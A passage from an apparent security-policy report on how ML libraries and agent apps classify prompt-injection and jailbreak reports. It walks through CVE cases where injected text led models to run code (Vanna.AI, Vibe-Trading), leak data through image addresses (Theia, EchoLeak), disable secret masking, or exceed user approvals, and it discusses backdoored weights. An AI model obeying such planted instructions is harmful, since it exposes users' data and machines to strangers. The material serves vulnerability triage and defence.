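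| PyTorch | Other vulnerabilities in PyTorch | Topics in the advice section, including untrusted models and prompt injection | Models are programs; network features omit checks for speed | Sandboxing, safe loading, minimal permissions for the model |
| vLLM | In practice, settings that fail to do what they say | No formal list; internal traffic is insecure by design | Speed, on Red Hat's account | Network isolation, a proxy in front, a sandbox for model-written code |

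### Open WebUI's rule for exceptions

Open WebUI manages accounts and permissions, which a library like llama.cpp doesn't do for the products built on it. Open WebUI's rule is still worth copying because it handles the reports that are hardest to sort, which involve both a manipulated model and a flaw in the code.

Open WebUI's *Agentic Application Risks* states the rule in a heading: "The test is where the defect lives, not who triggered it." Suppose a built-in tool searches a user's notes, and a planted instruction gets the model to search them for passwords. The tool worked as designed when it returned them, so a report of this is out of scope, however much damage follows. If the tool instead lacks an access check and returns another user's notes, the missing check is a vulnerability, even if a model exposed it by accident. The rule covers only the tools that Open WebUI ships. A user who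 writes a tool decides what it should do, so Open WebUI's maintainers have no intended behaviour of their own to compare it with.

This rule is close to the restored-guarantee test, but it relies on what the developers intended rather than on a documented guarantee. Intentions are a weaker standard because maintainers who receive an embarrassing report can always decide that they meant the code to work that way, and the reporter can't check. Maintainers who adopt the rule should list the intentions that matter.

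In Open WebUI, the model can't exceed the privileges of the user it is working for, but this protection is also weaker than it sounds. It protects users from each other, but Marvin's owner was allowed to read and forward the bank's messages, and the stranger's email exploited that permission. If Marvin had run on Open WebUI and the tools had worked as designed, this protection would not have helped the owner, and the policy would have excluded the report.

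### How llama.cpp narrowed its policy

Before January 2026, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* excluded the topics in its advice section and invited private reports of any other vulnerability in the project. On 11 January ngxson (2026), one of the project's maintainers, proposed a change titled *security: narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability*, and a colleague merged it the same day. The policy now lists the directories it covers, and problems elsewhere go to the public issue tracker.

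A second change followed within hours. In *security: make it clear about subtopics in server*, ngxson (2026) listed the server features and bugs that the policy doesn't cover. They include the web page, experimental features, denial-of-service bugs, and support for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting models to tools. People are supposed to use the web page and MCP on their own machine, like a desktop program, and ngxson wanted to stop people from reporting problems with MCP as vulnerabilities. ngxson thought the policy should cover the server only where it faces a public network.

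Despite the title, none of this changed the treatment of model behaviour. The same advice section had already put prompt injection out of scope, and the January changes removed flaws in code.

They also left a contradiction. An earlier edit to llama.cpp's policy had told users not to run the server on an untrusted network, and that advice is still in the section on topics that don't count as vulnerabilities. So the policy can be read as rejecting attacks over a public network, which are the only attacks on the server that ngxson wanted to cover. A reporter who finds such an attack should probably report it privately, since the pull request supports treating it as covered, but few reporters will look there.

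The exclusion of denial of service has a clearer effect. The maintainers now don't promise that one user's message can't take the server down for everybody, and they would treat a crash like those in Ding's tests as an ordinary bug. vLLM, by contrast, documents limits on the size of images and audio to prevent a request from exhausting the server's memory. A file that got past those limits would break a documented guarantee. Maintainers of the two projects could therefore classify similar crashes differently while following their own policies.

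In July 2026, Corona found the malicious-link flaw in the web page. If the user had enabled tools and allowed them to run, the attacker's message could lead to shell commands or stolen data. Requiring an API key didn't help if the victim's browser already had one. Because the web page was outside the policy's scope, Corona filed a public issue, as the policy asks, and attackers could read about the flaw as soon as users could.

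Open WebUI's *Security Policy* is better because it lets people privately report a finding that they know is out of scope but think would be irresponsible to publish. The maintainers promise to act on the report and to keep it confidential until they have. A good-faith report that they close as out of scope never counts against the reporter.

### Why maintainers draw the line

The best reason for a library's security policy to exclude model behaviour is that nobody can patch it. Open WebUI says that no fix to an application could stop a model from ever producing harmful output. The same is true of a library, which has even less control over how people use the model. If maintainers accepted a report of harmful output as a vulnerability, they would be committing to work they can't finish.

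Maintainers also have too little time to deal with jailbreak reports. Volunteers maintain llama.cpp "on a reasonable-effort basis" and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* lists ten vulnerabilities in the project, five of which were still unpatched on 1 June 2026. Two of those five were memory errors in the server with a severity of 9.2 out of 10. Cyera sells security products and has a reason to publicise its findings, but it also published patches for all five.

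However, the reasons that projects give in public may be incomplete. Open WebUI's policy used to attribute slow replies to a shortage of capacity. The project later edited the policy to attribute them to priorities instead, because the old wording made it look "informal, under-resourced and externally steerable". The edit changed no rule or timeline.

Machine-written reports have made the shortage worse. In an early version of its *Security Policy*, Open WebUI said it would no longer accept "low-effort" reports. In a later version, it complained of an "extreme rise" in reports clearly written by AI, most of which described no vulnerability, and threatened to ban people who hid their use of AI and sent in an invalid report. The current policy is milder, asking reporters to say whether AI helped and treating AI-assisted reports like any others. llama.cpp has become stricter. It used to allow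 AI-generated reports if people disclosed the use of AI and checked the result thoroughly, but it now refuses reports that an AI wrote alone and requires a working demonstration of the flaw.

The problem extends well beyond these two projects. The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum about AI and vulnerability discovery on 30 July, with more than 700 people registered. Some participants said the number of reports had grown tenfold or more. Many described ordinary bugs that reporters had presented as vulnerabilities, or findings that ignored what a product was supposed to protect against. Jessy Ayala, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, mentioned reports about files and functions that don't exist. Obvious junk is becoming rarer, but this doesn't save much work, because a polished report can be just as wrong and takes longer to refute.

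This evidence is fairly weak. The figures come from the comments of people who chose to attend, the facilitators called their poll a beta test, and a minority of participants had seen better reports or no change. Nobody counted how many reports concerned model behaviour. Still, open-source maintainers at the forum tended to say that automation had hardly reduced their manual work, which is consistent with the changes Open WebUI and llama.cpp have made to their policies.

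Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA told the forum that a SECURITY.md file gives AI systems better context and improves the findings those systems generate. If she is right, a clear clause on model behaviour in that file will prevent some bad reports.

### A model clause and three test reports

A clause for a library might read:

> This library runs models but does not control what they output. We do not treat it as a vulnerability when a model follows instructions in untrusted text (prompt injection), breaks its developer's rules (a jailbreak), or requests a tool that the application offered it, because no change to our code would prevent this. If you connect a model to tools or private data, you are responsible for limiting what it can do with them. We do accept reports of failures in our own code, whatever input triggers them, such as when it corrupts memory, runs a model publisher's program without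 the user's consent, shows one user another user's data, or ignores a documented security setting. If you are unsure whether a report is in scope, or if publishing an out-of-scope report could put people at risk, we ask you to write to us privately, and we will not hold a mistake against you.

The first test is the report about Marvin. The first paragraph excludes it because the model followed a stranger's text and requested a tool that the application had offered it. The researcher also learns from that paragraph that the developer who connected the model to the mail has to act.

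For the second test, suppose somebody reports that a certain prompt corrupts llama.cpp's memory. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) records a flaw of this kind, with a severity of 8.6. Before version b5721, the tokeniser mixed up signed and unsigned numbers when it compared sizes, and could write past the end of the memory it had set aside. The report is in scope under the second paragraph because the library's own code failed before the weights had computed anything. A shorter clause, such as "we do not accept reports about prompts", would exclude many jailbreaks, but it would also exclude this report. All text passes through the library before it reaches a model, so a report of an attack on the library's own code can easily look like a report about a prompt.

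Corona's report on the llama-server web page is harder to classify. Its title describes the flaw as a prompt injection, and the damage comes from a model that requests a tool, so a maintainer who read only the policy's first paragraph would close the report. The second paragraph should keep it in scope, since the page sends a message that the user never chose to send. But none of the policy's examples matches, and a maintainer could argue that opening a chat from a link is a feature. Any library that ships a web page should therefore add an example to its policy that covers code submitting a message in the user's name without the user's action.

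Maintainers might also want to add a promise that message text can never become a control token, but they should fix their tokeniser first. Going by Yang and colleagues' audit, Transformers would break that promise for most models under its default settings.

### Promises that the code cannot keep

A policy can also do harm by reassuring developers too much. The PyTorch and llama.cpp policies tell developers, in almost the same words, to handle hostile inputs by restricting the allowed characters, filtering out malicious scripts, converting special characters into safe forms and running a tool that detects injections. The llama.cpp policy says these measures are for "maximum security".

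Most of this list comes from the defence of websites and databases, where attacks depend on particular characters. The stranger who wrote to Marvin needed only plain English, which contains nothing to filter or convert. A detector may catch some of these emails, but it can't be relied on to catch the next one. Developers who follow the whole list may wrongly believe they have dealt with prompt injection, which is what David C of the NCSC worries about. PyTorch's policy also includes a single sentence advising developers to give the model only the permissions it strictly needs, which would have protected Marvin's owner better than all the filters.

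A security promise can be worth making even if it sometimes fails. PyTorch tells users never to load an untrusted weights file without the `weights_only` option, and describes loading with the option as secure "to our knowledge". OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* contains a report from someone who got a file to run code even with the option on, and who pointed out that users rely on the option because PyTorch's documentation treats it as safe. The promise was false at the time, but PyTorch's developers could make it true by fixing their own loading code. They could never do the same for a promise that no input will mislead a model.

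### Whether exclusion hides the risk from users

Critics object that the label "out of scope" hides a danger. A project that rejects a report publishes no advisory, so the people who run the software get no alert. *Open WebUI Agent Security Risks*, from Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security, warns that operators who deploy Open WebUI with its defaults get no input filtering, no check on outputs and no sandbox for code that runs on the server. However, Open WebUI leaves server-side code execution off until an administrator sets it up, and offers isolated containers for it. The lack of filters still matters to an operator who assumes that the application includes them.

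Open WebUI's rules on disputes make the objection stronger. If the maintainers close a report as out of scope and the reporter then takes it to another organisation that can assign a CVE ID, Open WebUI may bar that person from reporting again. The maintainers will reopen a case if they get new evidence, but they still judge their own decision. However, neither they nor other projects can always keep a flaw out of the public databases. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18581 llama.cpp* (2026) tracks a denial of service in llama.cpp's template parser, which llama.cpp's policy doesn't cover.

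Open WebUI's maintainers reply in *Known & Accepted Risks* that accepting a risk is a deliberate decision, and that they document what remains to avoid implying a guarantee they can't make. This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, because the page is public and names the risk. An advisory would normally tell users to install a fixed version, but none exists for prompt injection.

It works less well for Open WebUI's own criteria. According to the page, the project accepts a risk only if attackers can't reliably exploit it in practice, or if it exists only where an operator has deliberately enabled a feature. The success rates that Zhan and colleagues measured show that prompt injection fails the first condition with many models. An agent's tools probably meet the second, since someone has to enable them. But an instruction planted in an uploaded document can falsify a summary without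 any tools, and neither condition seems to cover that. Open WebUI is right that it can't patch the problem, but its page understates the remaining risk.

Also, only projects that have written a warning can give this reply. Transformers' policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so Hugging Face can't claim to have warned anyone there. Even a good warning in a library's repository reaches only developers. Marvin's owner will probably never open the SECURITY.md file of a library that Marvin uses, and will learn of the risk only if Marvin's developer reads the file and passes the warning on.

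## Telling when a prompt injection exposes a code vulnerability

The report about Marvin was out of scope for the library because the library's code worked as intended at every step. In other incidents, a model also follows a stranger's instruction, but the code around it then does something it shouldn't do for any model. A maintainer who closes such a report as "just prompt injection" leaves users with a flaw that a patch could fix.

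### From model output to a flaw in code

A model's answer is text, which does nothing until a program acts on it. The program may run it as code, use it to call a tool with special permissions, send a network request to an address it contains, or display it as a web page. Ordinary code can first check that a file is inside the project, that the user is allowed to read a record, or that an address is on an approved list. If the code skips a check that users rely on, it has a vulnerability, and the prompt injection is only how the attacker reached it.

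The check also has to be independent of the model, because an attacker who controls the model can turn off any check that the model can. Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's library of ready-made agent tools, includes one that reads the host machine's environment variables, which often hold cloud credentials. The tool masked such secrets, but according to CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a collection of CVE records from Luxembourg's incident response centre, a crafted prompt could turn the masking off (CVE-2026-115415). Amazon fixed the tool in version 0.8.6 and told users to replace any credentials it could have read.

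*When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), from the software-security company JFrog, calls an injection "isolated" if the model can only produce text and "integrated" if its output leads to commands or decisions. Integrated injections can do more damage, but the distinction doesn't show who is at fault, since Marvin's injection was integrated even though the library had done nothing wrong.

### Vanna.AI: a question that ran a program

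Vanna.AI is a Python library that lets people query a database in plain English. JFrog traced how the library's `ask` function handles a question. A model turns the question into an SQL query, which the library runs. The library then sends the model a second prompt, which includes both the question and the query, to get Python code that charts the results. The library passes this code to `exec`, a built-in function that runs any text as a program.

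JFrog's first attempt failed because the model replied with laughter instead of a query, and the database rejected the reply as invalid SQL. The researchers then put an instruction inside a valid query, which carried it to the second prompt, and the library ran their code and listed the files in its directory. Requiring valid SQL ensured only that the database could run the query, though it had looked like a safeguard. Vanna also passed the Python through its `_sanitize_plotly_code` function, which didn't stop JFrog's code.

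The flaw lets someone who should only be able to ask questions about data run programs on the server. Whether that gives an attacker new access depends on how Vanna is deployed. If a company puts Vanna behind a public question box, a visitor can gain whatever access the server's account has. An analyst who runs Vanna on a laptop and types her own questions gains nothing, because she can already run Python there.

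Tong Liu found the flaw independently, and it received a second identifier. Vulners' *CVE-2024-5826 Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection in vanna-ai/vanna* gives the lack of a sandbox as the root cause, while GCVE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) classifies the flaw as code injection. A sandbox would have limited what the model's program could reach. To prevent the code injection, Vanna's developers could have written the chart code themselves and let the model choose only the chart type and columns, so that nothing from the model went to `exec`.

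The only maintainer response JFrog reported was a hardening guide for users. The guide doesn't change the code or the model, so an operator who hasn't read it still has a library that runs whatever Python the model writes.

### When a library runs what the model writes

A library's maintainers generally aren't responsible for model output. The main exception is when a library, such as Vanna, executes that output itself or gives the model powerful tools by default, because its developers are then making a guarantee that their code can violate. Vanna's developers don't have to guarantee that the model will write good Python. But by offering `ask` as a way to query a database, they imply that asking a question won't give someone control of the server, and they can make that true by changing the code. The vulnerability report therefore passes the restored-guarantee test, which also covers unwritten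 guarantees that operators rely on.

Vanna's default setting strengthens the case for calling its flaw a code vulnerability. JFrog's *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024) notes that charts were on by default, so a developer who only wanted SQL could end up running model-written programs without knowing it. vLLM's code interpreter, by contrast, is off by default and exists to run the model's code, so running that code is expected behavior. A report would describe a flaw if it showed that the code had escaped from its container.

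Shell tools are harder to judge because running commands is their purpose. The agent Vibe-Trading could read web pages and pass commands from the model straight to a shell, with no list of permitted commands and no request for approval. According to the CVE record in CIRCL's collection (CVE-2026-114107), a stranger could run commands as root, the account with full control of the machine, by planting instructions in a web page.

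Vibe-Trading's developers connected a tool that reads any page to one that runs any command, with no check between them. That is a fault in ordinary code, because it let a stranger with no right to run anything on the machine run a command there. An approval step would at least have let the user stop it. The developers could have replied that the command tool did what it was built to do, and Open WebUI's rule for exceptions would apply if they had intended the tool to work without approval. Instead, the project published an advisory, and the record lists version 0.1.7 as fixed.

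### Eclipse Theia: files that replaced the assistant's instructions

Eclipse Theia, an open-source platform for building programming environments, includes an AI assistant. The Eclipse Foundation's *Identified Vulnerabilities in Eclipse Theia AI Features* separates "prompt injection primitives", which get an attacker's text to the model, from "impact vulnerabilities", which turn the model's output into harm. This is a good way to organise any such report because a maintainer can judge each half separately.

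In one of the attacks, the attacker publishes a code repository containing a prompt template file. The victim downloads the repository, opens it in Theia and sends the assistant a message. According to Eclipse Foundation's *Indirect Prompt Injection via Auto-Loaded Workspace Prompt Template Files in AI Chat*, versions before 1.71.0 loaded such files automatically, and the files could replace the assistant's system prompt. Theia's own code put the attacker's text where the developer's instructions belong, so the attacker didn't have to trick the model into confusing data with instructions.

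The original report also described folder names that contain instructions. The argument for a code flaw is weaker in this case, because Theia only showed the model a name and the model followed the instructions in it. The issue still got a separate request for a CVE ID, the Eclipse Foundation's *Indirect Prompt Injection via Adversarial Workspace File and Directory Names*.

To display an image from the web, a program sends a request to the image's address, and whoever runs the server hosting the image can read that address. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22551* explains that Theia's chat requested any image address the model wrote. A manipulated model could therefore send private text from the project to an attacker by including it in the address of an image on the attacker's server.

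EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) used the same route in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. A stranger's email could cause Copilot to put private data into an image address, which the victim's software requested without a click. This broke the boundary between the company's data and the outside network. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had no patch to install or inspect. Blocking the image request prevents the leak even if the model still follows the email's instructions.

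Theia's developers responded by disabling the assistant in folders the user hasn't trusted. According to Theia IDE's documentation, the program asks whether the user trusts a new folder's authors. Until the user agrees, the assistant stays off, Theia doesn't load the folder's templates, and a placeholder replaces external images. The folder's own settings also can't turn off confirmation for tools, which one of the original attacks had relied on doing.

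Once the user trusts the folder, all of these features come back. A template can change the assistant's instructions, a model can follow instructions in a folder name, and the chat can load external images. The patch lets users decide whether to trust a stranger's files before those files affect the assistant, but it doesn't protect someone who trusts the wrong folder. A permanent block on images from unapproved servers would have protected even that person from the image leak.

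### GitLab and DeepSeek-Reasonix: what a CVE record can leave out

GitLab, a code-hosting service, lets teams track their work in "issues", which can be private. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes the record for CVE-2024-3303, in which an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. This crosses a clear security boundary, because GitLab promises that only people with permission can read a private issue.

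The data path is less clear. According to the record's severity data, the attacker needed an account and another user had to take some action. This would fit an attacker who plants text for a colleague's assistant to read, since the assistant could open issues that the attacker could not. But this is an inference, and GitLab restricts access to both reports linked in the record.

GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, but the record doesn't describe the fix. The developers may have added a permission check, blocked the route by which the text left, or reworded the prompt. Either of the first two changes could keep the issue private even if the model still followed planted text. If they reworded the prompt, the issue's privacy would still depend on the model.

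A later GitLab record, CVE-2026-96893, is more useful to an outsider. The vulnerability, which an employee discovered, let a logged-in user insert content into an agent's instructions and possibly run commands as other users. According to CIRCL's copy of the record, the code failed to neutralise special elements when it assembled the conversation. Developers can find and repair that fault, much as they can with forged control tokens in chat templates.

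CIRCL's record for CVE-2026-123653, a vulnerability in the open-source coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix, identifies the faulty function, `discoverDocs`, and the exact patch, released in version 2.53.0. The file name of a linked write-up mentions command execution and AGENTS.md, a file in which a project keeps standing instructions for coding agents. The attack therefore probably works by getting the agent to add an AGENTS.md file from a stranger's repository to its prompt, which leads the model to run a command on the user's machine. The record also lists a second weakness, the acceptance of untrusted data along with trusted data, which supports this explanation.

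If so, the broken boundary is between a stranger's files and the instructions the agent treats as coming from its user. The record doesn't describe what the patch changed. Developers could make the agent ask for approval, either before it loads such a file or before it runs each command. Neither change would stop a model from following a bad instruction in a file the user has accepted, because agents read AGENTS.md so that the model will follow it.

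The record lists versions 2.0 to 2.52.0, but the original submission concerned version 1.17.8. An older version isn't necessarily safe just because the list leaves it out.

### The stub test

In each of these cases, a maintainer has to separate what the model did from what the code did. The simplest way is to replace the model with a stub, a few lines of code that always return the same hostile answer. If the harm still occurs without the model, better training can't be the whole fix.

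*Remote Code Execution via AI Agent-Mode workspace-escape file write* (zenniskayy, 2026) describes a second flaw in Theia, in the tools its AI assistant uses to change files. In Agent Mode, the assistant applies changes without asking for confirmation. The model supplies a file path, Theia joins it to the path of the project folder, and a tool writes the file. A relative path can lead out of that folder, so the code has to check where the combined path leads. Theia's developers had written a function that rejects paths outside the project folder, but the file-changing tools didn't call it.

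zenniskayy first tested this without a model. Theia's path-handling code accepted a hostile path and returned a location outside the project, and the compiled code for writing files then wrote there. When the file was one that a terminal runs on opening, the next terminal ran the planted commands. They ran as root, but that probably reflects the test container, where programs run as root by default. An attacker would get the permissions of whichever account runs Theia.

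The researcher then gave three real models a write tool and a README file with planted instructions. One requested a write outside the project, another wrote only inside it, and the third produced errors when using tools. A maintainer who had tested only the second model might have closed the report because the attack didn't work. The stub avoids this problem because it returns the same response every time.

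These tests seem to have run the stages in separate scripts rather than through Theia's chat window, so they don't by themselves rule out a check somewhere between the stages. The source code that zenniskayy quotes shows no such check, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-82217* confirms the flaw in versions from 1.73.0 up to, but not including, 1.75.0. A stronger test would put the stub inside the complete agent. In outline, with invented function names:

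```python
class StubModel:
    def reply(self, messages):
        self.received = messages
        return write_file_call(path=OUTSIDE, content="harmless marker")

def test_writes_stay_inside_project():
    run_agent(model=StubModel(), folder=PROJECT)
    assert not file_exists(OUTSIDE)
```

This test fails on the faulty code and passes once the code checks the path, whichever model the user installs. zenniskayy recommended adding the check to every tool and repeating it in the code that writes the file, so that a future tool would still be safe if its developer forgot the check.

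The check doesn't make the model more reliable, so the model can still obey a hostile README and damage files within the project. The check also wouldn't protect some of the files that zenniskayy lists as ones a computer might later execute, because they are normally inside the project folder.

The same stub can also test what reaches the model, because it records what it receives. For the template flaw, a tester could put a distinctive sentence in a template file, open the folder and look for the sentence in the recorded system prompt. In a similar flaw from CIRCL's collection, veans, a companion tool for the task manager Vikunja, copied project titles word for word into a coding agent's "authoritative instruction block" (CVE-2026-123498). The stub would record the copied text even if every model ignored it.

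### What the stub test can't settle

Suppose a tester replaces Marvin's model with a stub that asks to forward the bank's messages, and Marvin forwards them. The harm still happens without the real model, but this doesn't make the ML library vulnerable, because on its own the library would only turn the stub's text into a tool call, without sending anything. The test shows that the harmful code is in Marvin's application, but whether that code is vulnerable depends on what Marvin's developer promised.

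The test also does not apply when the harm is the text itself. A stub can return instructions for making a drug only if the tester writes them first, so the result is not evidence about the code. Likewise, it does not apply to a report that a chat assistant revealed its hidden instructions, if the attacker can only read them.

A tester can also put the stub in the wrong place. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-461* is an advisory about PraisonAI, a library for building agents. One of the advisory's demonstrations calls the library's command-running function directly from Python. Anyone who can add that line to a program can already run commands, so the demonstration shows that the function is dangerous but not that an outsider can reach it. The advisory therefore needs its separate scenario, in which an attacker influences the model through a document. A complete report has to show both that hostile output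 causes harm and that an attacker can influence the output.

### What a reporter should supply

A maintainer needs to know what the attacker gained, who lost by it, which code let it happen and what the stub test showed. For Theia's file tools, the answers fit in a few lines:

| Evidence | Theia's file tools |
|---|---|
| Privilege gained | Someone who could only write text for the assistant to read can write any file that Theia's account can write |
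| Victim | The person or company running Theia, and other users if they share the server |
| Code path | The model's file path goes through the function that joins it to the project folder and on to the file-writing code, with no check on the result |
| Expected behaviour | The tools stay inside the project, as the unused check suggests the developers intended |
| Stub result | The file appears outside the project with no model running |

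Vulnerability reporters most often need to think harder about what privilege the attacker gains. NVIDIA described an attack on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a malicious software package planted an AGENTS.md file. NVIDIA acknowledged that the attacker needed a compromised package and so already had a form of code execution. The finding may still matter if the agent can reach something that the package cannot, or if the agent hides the attacker's changes from the developer. But the report has to identify that extra access or concealment, because the attacker could already run code before the agent started.

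Reporters should also give the exact version and use a harmless marker file as proof instead of stealing a real password. A transcript from a live model is useful evidence that the attack can work in practice, but the maintainer will have to repair the code path.

### When the user has already authorised the action

Maintainers often answer prompt injection reports by pointing out that the user agreed to the action. This is a good answer if the program did what the user agreed to, so the maintainer has to check that it did.

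DeepSeek TUI, another coding agent, could do more than the user had approved. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45374* (2026) describes how the agent asked for approval before it started a background task. The user might see a request to fix some unfinished code and write a README. Once the user approved, the program created a second agent that could run any shell command without asking again. The request hadn't shown the user this shell access, so the approval didn't cover it.

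Another flaw in the same program is harder to classify. DeepSeek TUI asked for approval before opening an interactive program, such as a database client, but then let the model type into it freely. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Deepseek-Tui package* argues that the user approved opening the program once, for a stated purpose. A defender could argue that anyone who opens a database client expects commands to follow. But the advisory's argument is convincing because DeepSeek TUI did ask for approval when the model used its ordinary shell tool, so users had reason to expect the same protection when the model typed commands elsewhere.

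Requiring approval is a limited fix, too. DeepSeek TUI also ran a project's tests without asking, although tests are programs and a stranger's repository can contain hostile ones. Corgea's *DeepSeek TUI* suggests asking the user first. This would close the vulnerability, since the user would decide whether the code runs. But a user who approved hostile tests without reading them would suffer the same harm.

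A user who trusts a folder in Theia has not thereby accepted the risk from its assistant's file-writing flaw. Theia's maintainers could have argued otherwise, because the assistant works only in trusted folders and the trust dialog warns that code in the folder may run. But the user vouched only for the folder's authors, and the hostile text might come from a web page that the assistant read. The user also agreed to let the assistant edit only the project, not the rest of the computer.

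It is fairer to treat an approval as covering what the program showed the user, and what a reasonable user would expect to follow from it, than to accept every broad approval as consent. Otherwise, maintainers could stop most flaws from counting as vulnerabilities by adding a dialog that says the agent may do anything.

Whether the stranger's email exposed a vulnerability in Marvin's code depends on what the owner had authorized. If the owner had turned on a setting to forward mail to any address without asking, the stranger misused a permission the owner had given. Marvin's developer should reconsider offering that setting, but the code did what the setting allowed. If Marvin instead showed the owner one address and sent the mail to another, the code has a vulnerability, because the owner never approved the message that was sent.

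## Deciding on a CVE identifier and a weakness class

A maintainer who accepts a report usually wants a CVE ID for it, so that users can find out whether they are affected. Someone who reports a jailbreak may want one too. Whether an issue can get an ID depends on the CVE Program's rules, not on the project's SECURITY.md file, which covers only what the project will handle.

### What a CVE record has to contain

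The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which took effect on 8 August 2024, require a CVE record to identify at least one product that is or may be affected, using details such as its name and versions. The record must also give the type of vulnerability, describe the vulnerability in prose and link to a public reference. The rules recommend, but do not require, listing the fixed versions and taking the vulnerability type from the CWE catalogue.

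Before filling in a CVE record, a CNA has to decide that a vulnerability exists. The CVE program's definition includes harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

The table applies these requirements to two earlier examples. One is CVE-2026-4372, in which Transformers ran a model publisher's code without the user's permission. The other is the jailbreak in which a user ran a downloaded model on their own laptop and got instructions for making a drug.

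| Field | Status in the rules | Model-loading bug | Laptop jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Required | Hugging Face Transformers | The model's weights |
| Affected versions | Used to identify the product | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, on Pluto Security's account | The version the user tried; others unknown |
| Type of vulnerability | Required | Remote code execution through a configuration file | Empty: no CWE class clearly fits |
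| Security impact | Part of the definition | A stranger's code runs with the user's permissions | Empty: no data leaks and no service stops |
| Public reference | Required | Pluto Security's write-up | The user's own post |
| Fixed version | Recommended | 5.3.0 | Empty |

The lack of a fix matters least in this decision, because the rules tell CNAs to assign an ID whether or not a fix is available. Some published records list no fixed version. CIRCL has one such record, CVE-2026-126767, for REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant revealed its hidden instructions to logged-in users. Maintainers who say that no patch could stop a jailbreak have a good reason to keep it out of their own queue, but that reason alone doesn't rule out a CVE ID.

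The lack of security impact matters most. A reporter could argue that the model developer's ban on drug recipes is a security policy and that the jailbreak violated it. Under the rules, however, CNAs should not count a detection bypass, such as malware getting past a scanner, as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Refusing a request is similar to scanning for malware because the model has to recognise a forbidden request, which users can phrase in endless ways. By this comparison, breaking a general promise that a model is safe wouldn't justify a CVE ID, but breaking a promise that a filter blocks one exact string might.

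### NVIDIA's case against CVE IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts the CVE IDs that people propose for models into three groups. Some describe flaws in the surrounding software, such as insecure session handling, and NVIDIA would assign those IDs to that software. Others describe tampering with weights, datasets or repositories, which NVIDIA would mostly address by checking where files came from. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or following hostile prompts, which NVIDIA considers a property of machine learning in general.

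NVIDIA compares attacks on this behaviour to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time with a series of crafted queries. The database answers each query correctly, and the flaw is in the application that let the attacker send them. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model likewise "applies its parameters as trained", and that the application has failed to detect or limit the hostile input.

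NVIDIA proposes two questions for anyone considering a CVE ID for a model:

- When the model computed its output, did it fail at its intended function, and did that failure breach security?
- Is the issue unique to this model, so that an ID would help users identify and fix it?

NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases, including when attackers copy a model by querying it, extract its training data, or jailbreak it. When a model file runs malicious code as it loads, NVIDIA blames the file format and the framework, because converting the weights to a safe format removes the risk. This is consistent with how the Transformers bug in the table was treated.

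NVIDIA's one exception is a deliberately poisoned model, which it accepts may deserve a CVE ID because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track. An attacker can poison a model by planting examples in its training data that make it misbehave whenever its input contains a hidden trigger. Even for these models, NVIDIA often prefers to rely on checks of the file's origin.

### The objection that weights are products too

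Model weights have names and version numbers, developers distribute them, and other companies build on them. On the Hugging Face Hub, every revision has its own identifier. NVIDIA itself calls models "software artifacts". The CVE Program also forbids CNAs to decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and names artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples, so a CNA can't reject a request just because it concerns a model.

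NVIDIA's exception depends on whether the problem is specific to one model. NVIDIA could answer that it objects to the kind of failure and not to the technology, but its question about the intended function doesn't separate the cases well. If a model's function is to compute outputs from its weights, a poisoned model performs it perfectly, so the test would exclude NVIDIA's own exception. If the function is whatever the developer trained the model to do, an ordinary jailbreak is a failure, because the developer trained the model to refuse.

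That question gives NVIDIA a stronger argument against CVE IDs for ordinary jailbreaks. A CVE record marks versions as affected, unaffected or unknown, but models resist attacks to different degrees. If 4% of attacks succeed against a new version of a model, down from 40% against the old one, neither "affected" nor "unaffected" describes it. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, one sentence in the system prompt stopped nearly every injection on one model and none on another. Someone choosing between those models would want to know this, and a published benchmark would show it better than a CVE record.

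The objection is much stronger for memorised training data. NVIDIA regards such leaks as expected behaviour, to be controlled "at the system level" by monitoring queries or by differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a result. Suppose a hospital publishes weights that reproduce patients' records when prompted, and later publishes a version trained without those records. Anyone can run the first version on their own computer, where no application monitors the queries. Developers usually apply differential privacy during training, so that remedy also requires new weights. A CVE record could name the product, the affected version, the loss of confidentiality and the fixed version. NVIDIA's exception excludes this case because nobody poisoned the model deliberately, but an ID would still serve the purpose NVIDIA wants IDs to serve.

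The CVE rules and NVIDIA largely agree on poisoned weights. CNAs may treat a product as having a vulnerability if someone has modified it to be malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor. A CVE record would help users check whether they had downloaded the poisoned revision and replace it.

NVIDIA also argues that IDs for models would add noise without giving anyone useful guidance. But the CVE Program doesn't require an ID to provide guidance. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told the CVE Program's forum in July 2026 that CVE exists to solve a naming problem. Under the program's rules, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision is to assign an ID so that people can discuss the issue. Names are useful only if they distinguish one problem from another, though, and an ID for every jailbroken model would give thousands of names to much the same problem.

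A rule about products that depend on other products suggests a better approach. If several products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functionality, the CNA must give each its own ID when a secure way to use that functionality exists, and must give them all a single ID when none does. An application can use a language model fairly safely by limiting what the model's output can do, so applications that fail to set those limits should get separate IDs. If no safe use existed, one ID would have to cover every application built on a language model, which would help nobody decide what to update. Either way, the rule gives no reason to assign an ID to each jailbroken model.

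### The CVE Program's guidance on AI

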